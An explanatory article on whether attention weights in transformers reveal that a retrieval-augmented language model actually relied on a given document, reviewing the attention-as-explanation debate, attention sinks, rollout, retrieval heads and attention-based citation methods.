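# Does attention to evidence show that a language model used it?

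## What attention weights are and what it means to use evidence

Almost all language models that answer questions from documents are transformers. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier parts of a text to the point where the model is producing its next token (a word or a piece of a word). At each step, attention gives every earlier token a share between 0 and 1, called its attention weight. Anyone with access to the model's internals can look up these weights, but researchers disagree about how far a high weight on a document can be trusted as a sign that the answer came from it.

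In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) told a commercial assistant with web search that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was chief executive of the payments company PayPal. The assistant ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. If the assistant had instead received two documents in full, the outdated article and a current one naming Lores, and answered "Enrique Lores", it would have been correct, but an overseer would want to know which document the answer came from.

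In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents for a question and adds them to the model's input, and the model generates an answer from the combined text. The answer may not come from those documents, because the model also has parametric memory, which is what it retains from training and can produce without any document. The overseer has to tell these sources apart, and attention weights are the easiest thing to check.

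### How one attention head works

The standard form of attention goes back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. The model represents each token in the input as a vector, a long list of numbers. An attention head is one of many parallel units that operate on these vectors. From the vector at the current position the head computes a query, q. From the vector at each position j, up to and including the current one, it computes a key, kⱼ, and a value, vⱼ. The dot product of the query with a key is the score of that position, and dividing by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors, keeps the scores from growing too large. A function named softmax then turns the scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides the result by the total over all positions:

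αⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σₙ exp(q · kₙ / √d)

output = Σⱼ αⱼ vⱼ

The weights α always add up to 1. None of them is exactly 0, since an exponential is always positive, so every token the head can reach gets some share, however small. People looking at pictures of attention tend to forget the second line, where the head outputs a sum of value vectors and the weights set only how much of each vector goes into the sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that the choice of tokens a head moves information from is separable from the information it moves.

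Suppose that the model is about to produce the name of PayPal's chief executive and, for simplicity, that each relevant sentence is a single token. In one head, the scaled scores are 2.64 for the outdated sentence, 1.61 for the current one and 0 for everything else. Their exponentials are about 14, 5 and 1, which sum to 20, so the weights are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Suppose also that, at the full weight of 1, the corresponding values would change the model's score for "Lores" minus its score for "Chriss" by −0.5, +4 and 0.

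| Part of the input | Attention weight | Push of its value towards "Lores" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated sentence | 0.70 | −0.5 | −0.35 |
| Current sentence | 0.25 | +4 | +1.00 |
| Everything else | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The head adds 0.65 in favour of Lores. The outdated sentence has almost three times the weight of the other, so somebody who saw only the weights would pick it, but the sentence with the smaller weight decides the outcome.

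These figures are invented, but real models show such mismatches. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that in the early model GPT-2, tokens that get little attention can have much longer value vectors than the rest. By its arithmetic, a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 counts for twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) reports the reverse mismatch in Google's BERT, where the separator between two paragraphs gets very large weights but has small value vectors, so the two largely cancel. For ordinary words, it reports almost no such relation between weight and vector length.

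Direction matters as well as length, since a value can point away from the output and so subtract from it, as the outdated sentence does above. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) therefore defines a token's contribution as the product of its attention weight, the length of its value relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between the two. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the weight alone accounted for 45% of the variance in contributions among tokens other than the first, while weight and direction together accounted for 83%. Attention weights are thus informative, but they leave more than half of the variance unexplained. These contributions are also only to the output of a single layer, and the model does more computation before it produces an answer.

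### Many heads and one running sum

A transformer stacks its attention heads in layers. The basic version of BERT, which is small by present standards, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so each position in the text has 144 sets of attention weights. After the heads, each layer also has a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately and has no attention weights.

The vector at each position is a running sum, which Elhage and colleagues call a residual stream. It starts as the token's own representation, and every head and feed-forward network adds its output to it. At the end, the model converts the sum at the last position into a score for each possible next token. The +0.65 from the head above is one term in such a score. Another head may add −2, and a feed-forward network may add +3 for "Lores" based on something the model learned in training. The attention weights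 on the two documents would not reflect that +3.

The running sum also means that, past the first layer, the vector at a position no longer represents just the token there, because earlier heads have added information from elsewhere. A head that puts its weight on the full stop after "Lores" may be picking up the name. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, a 2026 paper, measures this indirect route in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with prompts that state a fact such as the name of the user's dog. Blocking direct attention from the answer position to the stated name removed 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt, and did so only in the last five-layer window tested. The rest reached the answer through other tokens.

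Some recent models don't fit this picture. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that 69 of the 93 layers in Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, use linear attention, which folds all earlier tokens into one state of fixed size and keeps no separate entry for each token. In K3.1 Pro, the November version, the other 24 layers attend to at most 2,048 selected positions at each step. The model also no longer uses the plain running sum. It retrieves selectively from earlier layers, whereas older designs accumulate their outputs uniformly (Kimi, 2026). *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) also mixes linear and full attention, in a ratio of three to one. In models like these, only roughly a quarter of the layers have attention weights of the familiar kind.

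### Attention sinks and the attention on a passage

Because a head's attention weights must add up to 1, the head has to assign weight even when no token matches the query well. In most trained models, that weight goes to the first token, whatever it is. Tokens that collect attention this way are called attention sinks, a term from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured an average of 46.7% of attention on the first token across the layers of one model, and 83% in a single layer.

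Experiments support the explanation that attention sinks form because the weights must add up to 1. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that sinks did not form in models of up to a billion parameters when softmax was replaced with a function whose weights need not add up to 1. Qiu and colleagues kept softmax but added a gate that lets a head scale down its own output, and the first token's share of attention fell to 4.8%. The gate may have this effect only in models above a certain size, since Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, did not reproduce it in models of about a million parameters.

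A sink still has some effect on the model's output. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vector towards zero in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's predictions got worse. They conclude that the sink's value opposes those of other tokens and cancels the drift that would otherwise build up from many small weights. This function is unrelated to the question of who runs PayPal. For the overseer, the sink matters in practice because it makes the other weights look small. A head with 0.47 on the first token has 0.53 left for both documents, the question and everything else, so a weight of 0.20 on the current document is more than a third of what remains.

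It should be clear by now that "the attention on the current document" is not yet a quantity. For one head in one layer, at one step of the answer, one can add up the weights on all tokens of the passage:

attention mass on the passage = Σ αⱼ, over all tokens j in the passage

The sum depends on the head, the layer and the step. The step matters because once the model has produced "Enrique", it may produce the surname "Lores" with little use of the document. The attention mass at the step that produces "Lores" can therefore be low even when the answer depends entirely on the document.

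Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, average the attention mass over the tokens of the answer but keep each head separate, and they illustrate why heads should not be combined. They asked Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football report. Head 4 in layer 19 put high weights on "27", "21" and "25", the three distances that the model then gave in its answer. Two other heads, in layers 6 and 25, put high weights on seemingly unrelated parts of the report. An average over all heads would mix these three patterns. Allchin (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, got different results from the same models by pooling the weights in different ways.

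### Availability, attention, influence and support

Discussions of whether a model "used" a document often run together four claims that can come apart.

Evidence is the part of the input that contains what is needed to answer correctly. It is available if it is anywhere in the input. In the original PayPal episode, the assistant opened no page, so none of the pages was available, however high it ranked in the search results. In the altered case, both documents are available, but the model may not have attended to the current one. A document is attended to when specified heads, at a specified step, give it substantial attention mass. The model could answer "Lores" while many heads put nearly all their weight on the first token and the question. Because softmax never returns exactly zero, "attended to" is a matter of degree, and someone has to choose the threshold.

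From here on, a model "uses" a passage, and the passage influences the answer, if removing or changing the passage would change the answer or its probability. Cohen-Wang and colleagues adopt essentially the same definition. Suppose the single head from the table is the whole model. If the current sentence is removed, the other weights increase to compensate, the total falls from +0.65 to −0.47, and the answer becomes "Chriss". If the outdated sentence is removed instead, the weight on the current one rises from 0.25 to 0.83, and the total rises from +0.65 to +3.33. Both documents therefore influenced the answer, in opposite directions. An overseer who asks where "Lores" came from presumably means the document whose removal changes the answer.

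It is easy to construct a case in which a model attends to evidence that doesn't influence its answer. Suppose that the model had finished training in the autumn of 2026, on text that named Lores many times. When it receives the current document, several heads put large weights on the right sentence, and the model answers "Enrique Lores". If we delete the document, the model gives the same answer with the same probability, because the answer came from parametric memory. A reader couldn't tell this from the wording of the answer. Testing only on recent facts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Walters and colleagues chose facts that had changed after the models' training ended, and the assistant still got 24 of 103 open questions right with its search switched off.

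A passage supports a claim if its text backs the claim, whether or not the model relied on it. A person can check this by reading the two texts, without access to the model. In the example just given, the current document supports the answer but did not influence it. A document can also influence an answer without supporting it. For example, a document that states only that PayPal has replaced Chriss might lead the model to drop the old name and answer "Lores", a name it learned in training, even though the document does not state that Lores runs the company.

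Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction for citations in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on it. If a model answers from parametric memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then attaches a document that agrees, the citation is correct but not faithful. To look for such cases, they took short phrases from the cited answers of Command R+, a model built for RAG, appended them to other documents and ran the questions again. The model cited the altered document in 57% of cases when it was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% when it was random. This suggests that matching words can attract a citation, but it is only indirect evidence of unfaithfulness, because the test doesn't show what produced the answer.

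There are three main views on whether a model's attention to a passage shows that the passage influenced its answer. Some researchers hold that attention weights do not explain a model's answers, so a high weight on a passage does not prove that the answer came from it. Others reply that the weights of a few well-chosen heads do show where an answer came from, especially those of retrieval heads, which reliably point to the part of the input that the model is copying or drawing information from. The third view is that researchers can tell whether the model used the evidence only by ablation, which here means removing or changing the evidence to see whether the answer changes.

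## The view that attention weights do not explain a model's answers

Researchers who hold this view accept that attention weights are real quantities in the computation, but argue that a head putting 0.70 of its weight on a sentence does not show that the model gave its answer because of that sentence. If it did, they argue, removing the words with the highest weights should change the answer most, and shifting the weights to different words should change the answer too. Suppose someone moved the weight in the PayPal example from the current article to the outdated one, and the model still answered "Lores". The new weights would then explain the answer as well as the old ones, even though they point to a different document.

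Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested both expectations and found that neither held consistently.

### The experiments of 2019

Their models were small recurrent networks, the usual design before transformers took over. Such a network reads a text one word at a time, here in both directions, and produces a vector hₜ for each word, called its hidden state. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight αₜ, and the model predicts from the weighted sum. For a yes-or-no task:

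prediction = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜ hₜ)

Here θ is a vector of learned numbers, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Each word has one attention weight, so there is no head or layer to choose. Jain and Wallace trained these models to classify film reviews, news articles, tweets and hospital discharge summaries, to answer questions about CNN articles and short artificial stories, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

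To test the first expectation, they compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. Leave-one-out deletes the word and records how much the output changes, which is close to influence as defined above. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the word's representation, with the attention weights held fixed. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, attention and leave-one-out correlated at about 0.30, so they put roughly 65% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Across all tasks, the average correlation ranged from 0.05, for telling hockey posts from baseball posts, to 0.44. Attention correlated about as well with gradients, and on nearly every task gradients agreed better with leave-one-out than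 attention did.

Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network caused the low correlation between attention weights and gradients. Its hidden state for a word can hold information from every other word in the text, so a weight on that state is weak evidence about the word itself. Results from a simpler model, which processed each word separately before the attention layer, were consistent with this. On film reviews, the simpler model's attention weights correlated with gradients at 0.65, compared with 0.37 for the recurrent model.

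Jain and Wallace tested the second expectation by changing only the attention weights and keeping the hidden states fixed. In one example, the model gave a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time" a score of 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative, with a high weight on "waste". A different set of weights that favoured "was" gave the same score, and randomly shuffling the weights changed it by a median of only 0.006. For every text, they then searched for the weights that differed most from the model's own while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 in question answering. They measured this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. The search often found weights with a divergence close to 0.69.

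One of their toy stories, which resembles the overseer's problem, reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The model put its attention weight on "garden" in Sandra's sentence. The search moved the weight to "garden" in John's sentence, and the output changed by 0.003. Someone who saw only the second set of weights would conclude that the model had reached the right answer from the wrong evidence.

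The one exception was that moving the attention weights did change the output when the model classified a patient as diabetic, probably because a few words in the discharge summary are enough to identify the diagnosis.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked a less demanding question. They tested only whether the weights rank the hidden states by their importance to the rest of the model, regardless of how the model had computed those states from the words. Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers by topic, and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp by rating. Serrano and Smith set selected attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and ran the final layer again.

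Serrano and Smith found that removing the highest attention weight usually changed a model's output more than removing a random one, as a defender of attention would hope. But in recurrent models that attended to whole sentences, neither removal changed the label for 84% to 90% of texts, even though these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. They then removed weights from highest to lowest until the label changed, and counted the removals. They repeated this in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model that mixed context into the hidden states, texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered texts where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. Many models that attended to single words kept the same label until the weights on a large fraction of the words had been removed.

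The label may change only after many removals even if the highest weight was on an important word. As Serrano and Smith point out, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it. Their comparison between models is more informative. In models without the component that combines each word with its context, far fewer removals were needed to change the label, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients or better. They conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance and is not a fail-safe indicator.

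### The reply and what survives it

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but criticized the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights for each text separately, without using those parameters, so they had not shown that any model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", and that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. An average film review in the data has 179 words, and the model reduces them to one number, so many sets of weights can be expected to lead to the same number. They added that shuffling the weights without changing the output was much harder in question answering on CNN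 articles, where there are more possible answers. Of all the tasks, that one is closest to answering from documents.

They proposed four tests of their own. In one, they trained the same model with equal weights on all words. On the two news tasks, this lowered F1, a score that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01. They dropped those tasks, on the principle that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". In another test, they trained the model eight times from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. The weights hardly varied on short film-review sentences, but they varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients are less impressive.

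Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained a complete adversary, a single model trained to imitate the original's predictions on all texts while keeping its attention weights far from the original's. It succeeded, though the results were less extreme than those of the text-by-text search. On film reviews, the adversary's weights diverged from the original's by 0.405 on average, and its F1 score was 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. In the remaining test, they fed fixed attention weights to a simple model that processes each word without its context. If the weights mark the words that matter, this model should do better with them than with equal weights.

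| Task (F1 score) | Full model, learned weights | Full model, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, full model's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Short review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

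The original model's weights helped on all four tasks. The adversary's weights were much worse guides on every task except anaemia, where most of the test cases belong to one class. On two tasks, the adversary's weights were worse than equal weights.

This makes it hard to argue that learned attention weights are arbitrary. They carry information about which words are useful for the task, and a second model can use it. This does not show that the first model relied on those words, since a word can be useful for a task without influencing a particular prediction. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) supports a similarly limited claim. In recurrent models with one common type of attention, the highest weights went to the hidden states that carried the most information about the output, but when the weights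 were close together, their order meant little.

A weaker form of the claim that attention weights are not a unique explanation still holds. A whole model can reach nearly the same predictions with quite different weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should worry anyone who wants one true account of how inputs lead to outputs. The weak correlations are also still valid as measurements, but researchers dispute what they mean. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a later objection by Neely and colleagues, who found that many importance measures agree poorly with one another. A measure's low agreement with attention is therefore evidence against attention only if that measure is itself nearly right.

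The leave-one-out correlations matter more than the alternative weights for judging whether a model used its evidence. Changing the weights does not remove a passage from the text. In the story about Sandra, one can move the weight off Sandra's sentence and keep the answer, but the hidden states still come from a network that read that sentence. Without the sentence, the model might well lose the answer. Alternative weights therefore show that different attention could have produced the same answer, but they do not show which sentence the answer depended on.

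### What changed with transformers

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the early studies mostly examined models that classify texts. Their figures therefore do not apply to models that write answers. But these models share the problem that Jain and Wallace suspected in recurrent networks, because the later layers of a transformer also attend to vectors that mix information from several tokens.

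Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to estimate what share of the vector at each position in BERT comes from the input token at that position. The median was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, another token contributed more than the position's own in 30% of cases. A large weight on the position of "Lores" in a late layer is therefore a weight on a vector that comes mostly from other tokens.

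Even after mixing, a simple learned transformation of the last layer's vectors identified the original word 93% of the time. Brunner and colleagues also found that most of the mixing is local, with the nearest neighbours contributing most on average. The overseer usually wants to know about a passage rather than a single word. If the vector at "Lores" contains much of the information in its own sentence, the total attention on the passage may be informative even if the weight on one word is not. However, their texts averaged only 58 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about long prompts with many documents.

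They also proved that the weights in a transformer head are not unique. If there are enough tokens, different weights can give the same weighted sum of value vectors. Take three tokens whose values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. In general, suppose that some changes δⱼ to the weights satisfy

Σⱼ δⱼ vⱼ = 0 and Σⱼ δⱼ = 0

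Whenever the number of tokens exceeds the length of the value vectors by more than one, some small changes to the attention weights leave the output the same and keep the sum of the weights at 1. The value vectors have length 64 in BERT, and a prompt with a few documents has thousands of tokens.

The proof has the same weakness as the text-by-text search, because it does not show that the model's queries and keys would ever produce the alternative weights. But it does show that part of an attention pattern may have no effect on the head's output. Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting that part and reading only the remainder, which they call effective attention.

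### Two repairs

Some researchers responded by correcting the weights instead of giving them up. To correct for the mismatch they had found in BERT between attention weights and the length of value vectors, Kobayashi and colleagues replace the weight αⱼ on a token with

‖αⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, where f(x) = (xWᵛ + bᵛ)Wᴼ

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, Wᵛ and bᵛ turn it into a value vector, Wᴼ converts the value into the form that the head adds to the running sum, and the double bars stand for length.

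They tested the correction on translation from German to English, using text in which human annotators had marked which German word corresponds to which English one. They took the best match for each word from each attention layer and counted the errors. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 29.8% for raw weights and 25.0% for corrected weights. Two established word-matching programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. The choice of layer mattered far more than the correction, since the average error rate over all layers was 68.5% for raw weights and 60.4% for corrected ones.

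The corrected score still has no sign. In the earlier invented example, it would correctly rank the current article first, but it would not show that the outdated article pushed the model in the opposite direction. The formula also covers only the attention step, so it omits the feed-forward networks and the mixing already done by earlier layers.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, took up the mixing across layers. Their method, attention rollout, treats each attention weight as the proportion of information that moves from one position to another, and follows these proportions back to the input. For each layer l, they average the attention weights over all heads into a table W(l), with one row for each position. They then combine it with the identity matrix I, which represents the information that stays where it is in the running sum, and multiply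 the layers together:

A(l) = 0.5 W(l) + 0.5 I

R(l) = A(l) · R(l − 1), starting with R(1) = A(1)

The entry of R(l) in row i and column j is the estimated share of position i, after layer l, that comes from input token j.

In a small example, the full stop after "Lores" puts a weight of 0.8 on "Lores" and 0.2 on itself in layer 1, while the answer position attends only to itself. In layer 2, the answer position puts 0.9 on the full stop, 0.1 on itself and practically nothing on "Lores". Judging by the layer 2 weights alone, the name seems to have played no part. Rollout multiplies half the weight from the answer position to the full stop (0.45) by half the weight from the full stop to "Lores" (0.4), which gives the name a score of 0.18.

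Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". They replaced words one at a time with a blank token and measured how much this changed the probability of the correct class. The final layer's raw weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, while rollout reached 0.71. A variant called attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow, did about as well. Rollout's advantage over raw weights almost disappeared in DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, when classifying the sentiment of film reviews. On that task, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

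Rollout leaves out the value vectors, the feed-forward networks and the differences between heads, and it assumes that exactly half of the information stays in place at every layer. Like the corrected weights, it has no negative scores. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that rollout is biased towards the start of the input in models that generate text, because each token can attend only to earlier ones. Attention sinks make this bias much worse. If every position gave 47% of its weight to the first token, about the average that Qiu and colleagues measured in one model, rollout would keep only 76.5% of the other tokens' combined share at each layer. After ten layers, the question and the documents together would have about 7%.

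### What the debate left unsettled

The two sides agreed on most of the measurements but drew opposite conclusions, largely because they meant different things by "explanation". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish a plausible explanation, which convinces people, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. They found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness. By their analysis, Jain and Wallace assumed that similar decisions on similar inputs must come from similar reasoning, so two different sets of attention weights for one decision discredit both. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the assumption that two models reason alike if they make the same predictions, and therefore wanted to see a whole second model.

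Neither assumption is safe for a model that can give the same answer from a document or from parametric memory. Jacovi and Goldberg also think it is unproductive to refute an explanation method with a single counterexample, since every explanation is a simplification and will fail somewhere. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

The experiments also lacked an independent standard for which words the model needed, since leave-one-out scores and gradients both come from the model itself. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) makes this criticism of rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema had compared only with scores from the same network. Human judgement cannot simply serve as the standard because, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, people mark the words that a model should rely on, and it may rely on others. Later researchers avoided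 this problem by constructing inputs in which only one passage could supply the answer.

Researchers still disagree about this, even though newer models have replaced the ones that started the debate. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cautions that attention scores may not identify the explanation of an output, and reports that methods combining them with gradients generally do better. Others still defend attention as a partial explanation, but they now test the weights. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents the weights on the sentences of a legal case as useful explanations of a model's statute predictions, and tests them by deleting the sentences with the highest weights to see whether the prediction changes.

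## The view that a few attention heads show where an answer came from

Attention rollout averages the weights of all heads in a layer before tracing them back to the input. Researchers who hold the second view think this averaging hides where an answer came from, because only a few heads find information in a document. Their evidence is that those heads locate the right passage better than an average over all heads does, and that a model without them can no longer recall what is in the passage.

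### The discovery of retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found these heads with a needle-in-a-haystack test. The model receives a long text with one unrelated sentence (the needle) in it, and a question that only the needle answers. In one test, the needle was a statement that San Francisco has nothing better to offer than a sandwich in Dolores Park when the sun is out. Wu and colleagues checked by hand that the models could not answer the questions from knowledge stored in their parameters.

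They then scored every head by how often it copies. A head copies a token if its largest attention weight is on a token in the needle, and the model generates that same token at that step. If k is the set of tokens in the needle and gₕ is the set that head h copies, then

retrieval score of h = |gₕ ∩ k| / |k|

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. In models from four families, only 3% to 6% of the heads passed, and 45% to 73% never copied anything.

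A high score shows only that a head's attention coincides with the output, so the researchers also masked heads to see how the model did without them. With the top 50 retrieval heads masked, about 5% of all heads, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test. Masking 50 random heads did much less damage. Without its top retrieval heads, a Llama 2 model gave a fluent but wrong answer, recommending a trip to the beach. When only some of the retrieval heads were masked, models tended to recall part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park.

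The effect also appeared in ordinary question answering. On questions about news articles too recent for Mistral-7B to have learned, masking retrieval heads lowered the F1 score by 9.2% and 23.1% in two conditions, while masking random heads made no significant difference. But on standard tests where the model answered without written reasoning, masking either kind of head had little effect, presumably because the model answered from parametric memory. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) similarly reports that ablating the heads it identifies severely degraded retrieval from the input, but models could still answer questions such as which country Paris is in.

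The same few heads may not do the copying at every step. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copying test to each generated token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads copied at each step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads did so at least once. Masking the heads that were copying at a given step damaged recall far more than masking the same number of heads with the highest average scores. This comparison favours the heads chosen step by step, because Lin and colleagues let the model generate each token first and then masked exactly the heads that had attended to it. Still, someone who looks at only one fixed head will miss some of the copying.

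Using a fixed set of heads may reduce accuracy only slightly. Lin and colleagues used five heads to select which parts of a text a model could see while it answered questions that combine several facts. Llama-3.1-8B gave exactly correct answers to 45.6% of questions with heads predicted afresh at each step, and to 39.8% with a fixed set. The gain was under two percentage points in three other models, and a fifth model did better with the fixed set.

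### Heads that respond to the question

The copy score overlooks any head that finds a passage which the model then paraphrases. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore score heads by their attention from the question to the evidence. For head h, question q and document d,

QRscore = (1/|q|) Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ, over all tokens i in q and j in d

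where αᵢⱼ is the head's attention weight from token i to token j. This is the attention mass on the document, averaged over the tokens of the question. Zhang and colleagues computed it for the documents known to contain the evidence in 70 questions about long chat histories, and kept the heads with the highest averages. They call these query-focused retrieval heads.

Only 8 of the top 32 query-focused heads in Llama-3.1-8B were also among its top 32 original retrieval heads. Masking the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the 32 original heads did much less harm, even though Wu and colleagues' method uses that test to select them. The selection of query-focused heads is also fairly stable, as three separate samples of 128 questions gave sets of 64 heads that shared at least 50 with one another.

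Zhang and colleagues also used different sets of heads to rank the messages in a chat history by attention mass, and measured what percentage of the relevant messages each set recovered:

| Heads used | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| All heads | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| 16 original retrieval heads | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| 16 query-focused heads | 85.6 | 83.2 |

This is good evidence that averaging over all heads loses information, although the average is far from useless.

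Some passages attract attention regardless of the question. When ranking passages, Zhang and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score that each passage gets when the question is just "N/A". *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) makes a similar subtraction earlier, when selecting the heads.

These scores use attention from the question, so they are complete before the model generates any of its answer. They can show the overseer which passages match the question, but not which of those passages the model then relied on. For example, the outdated and the current article about PayPal both match a question about its chief executive.

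*HeadMem* (2026) reports that the heads it detects in Llama and other models look up the question's tokens in the text and miss evidence that shares no token with the question. If the question is "Who runs PayPal?", such heads could miss the sentence "Lores took over as chief executive in March". With the top 64 heads masked, Llama scored 7.1 on a retrieval test, but with 64 random heads masked, its median score was only 48.2. Masking that many heads of any kind seems to do considerable damage, so comparisons with random heads may need some caution.

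### Attribution with a single head

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, used one attention head to identify which part of a text an answer came from. The questions were extractive, meaning that their answers appear word for word in the text. To find the head, the researchers needed cases in which the model was certainly answering from the text, so they changed facts that models can recall without it. For example, one text placed Seattle's Space Needle in New York. A model that answers "New York" must have taken the answer from the text.

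They ran the model on this text and then on a corrupted version with an unrelated place and question. Next, they copied the output of one component, such as an attention head, from the corrupted run into the original run and left the other components as they were. The importance of the component was

score = 1 − P(original answer after the copy)

averaged over the questions. The score is high if the model loses its answer when that component no longer carries the right information. Replacing ten heads together was enough for a score above 0.95. When the model answered from parametric memory, the corresponding set had more than 30 heads, and feed-forward networks mattered more. The two sets overlapped little.

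Basu and colleagues looked for the head with the most concentrated attention (the lowest entropy) among those that mattered for answering from the text. In Vicuna-7B, this was head 30 in layer 18, whose attention peaked sharply on the answer in the text. Their method, AttnAttrib, takes the sentence where this head's weight is highest at each step of the answer and ranks the sentences by that weight, without running the model a second time. On three sets of extractive questions, it identified the source more accurately than asking the model for the source, matching sentences by similarity or using gradients. On one of these sets, HotpotQA, its F1 score was about 20% better.

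In *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) use attention weights to find evidence for individual spans of an answer, and add a grammatical analysis to fill out the meaning of each span. In *MultAttnAttrib*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) use eight heads to extend attribution to documents with images. To choose the heads, they replace the evidence with material of the same size from another document and select those whose attention to that position drops sharply. This excludes heads that favour a position regardless of its content.

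The results for text were modest. In Qwen3-VL-30B, the eight heads reached an F1 score of 0.60 on questions with evidence in text, and heads chosen by attention alone did equally well. Prompting the model to cite numbered blocks of text reached 0.76. The attention method's advantage was in locating images, where it scored 0.78 and no competing method exceeded 0.62.

### Citations read from attention

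RAG systems commonly ask the model to write its own citations. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) found no single head that controls these citations in Llama-3.1-8B. The decision to cite depended on many heads and feed-forward networks, and relied heavily on matching names in the document with names in the question. A model can therefore produce a citation by a process partly separate from the one that produced the answer.

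*Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission, proposes using a program to convert the attention weights of one head into citations. The model answers as usual, without writing citations, while the program records the weights. The method doesn't require training the model, but someone has to choose the head in advance.

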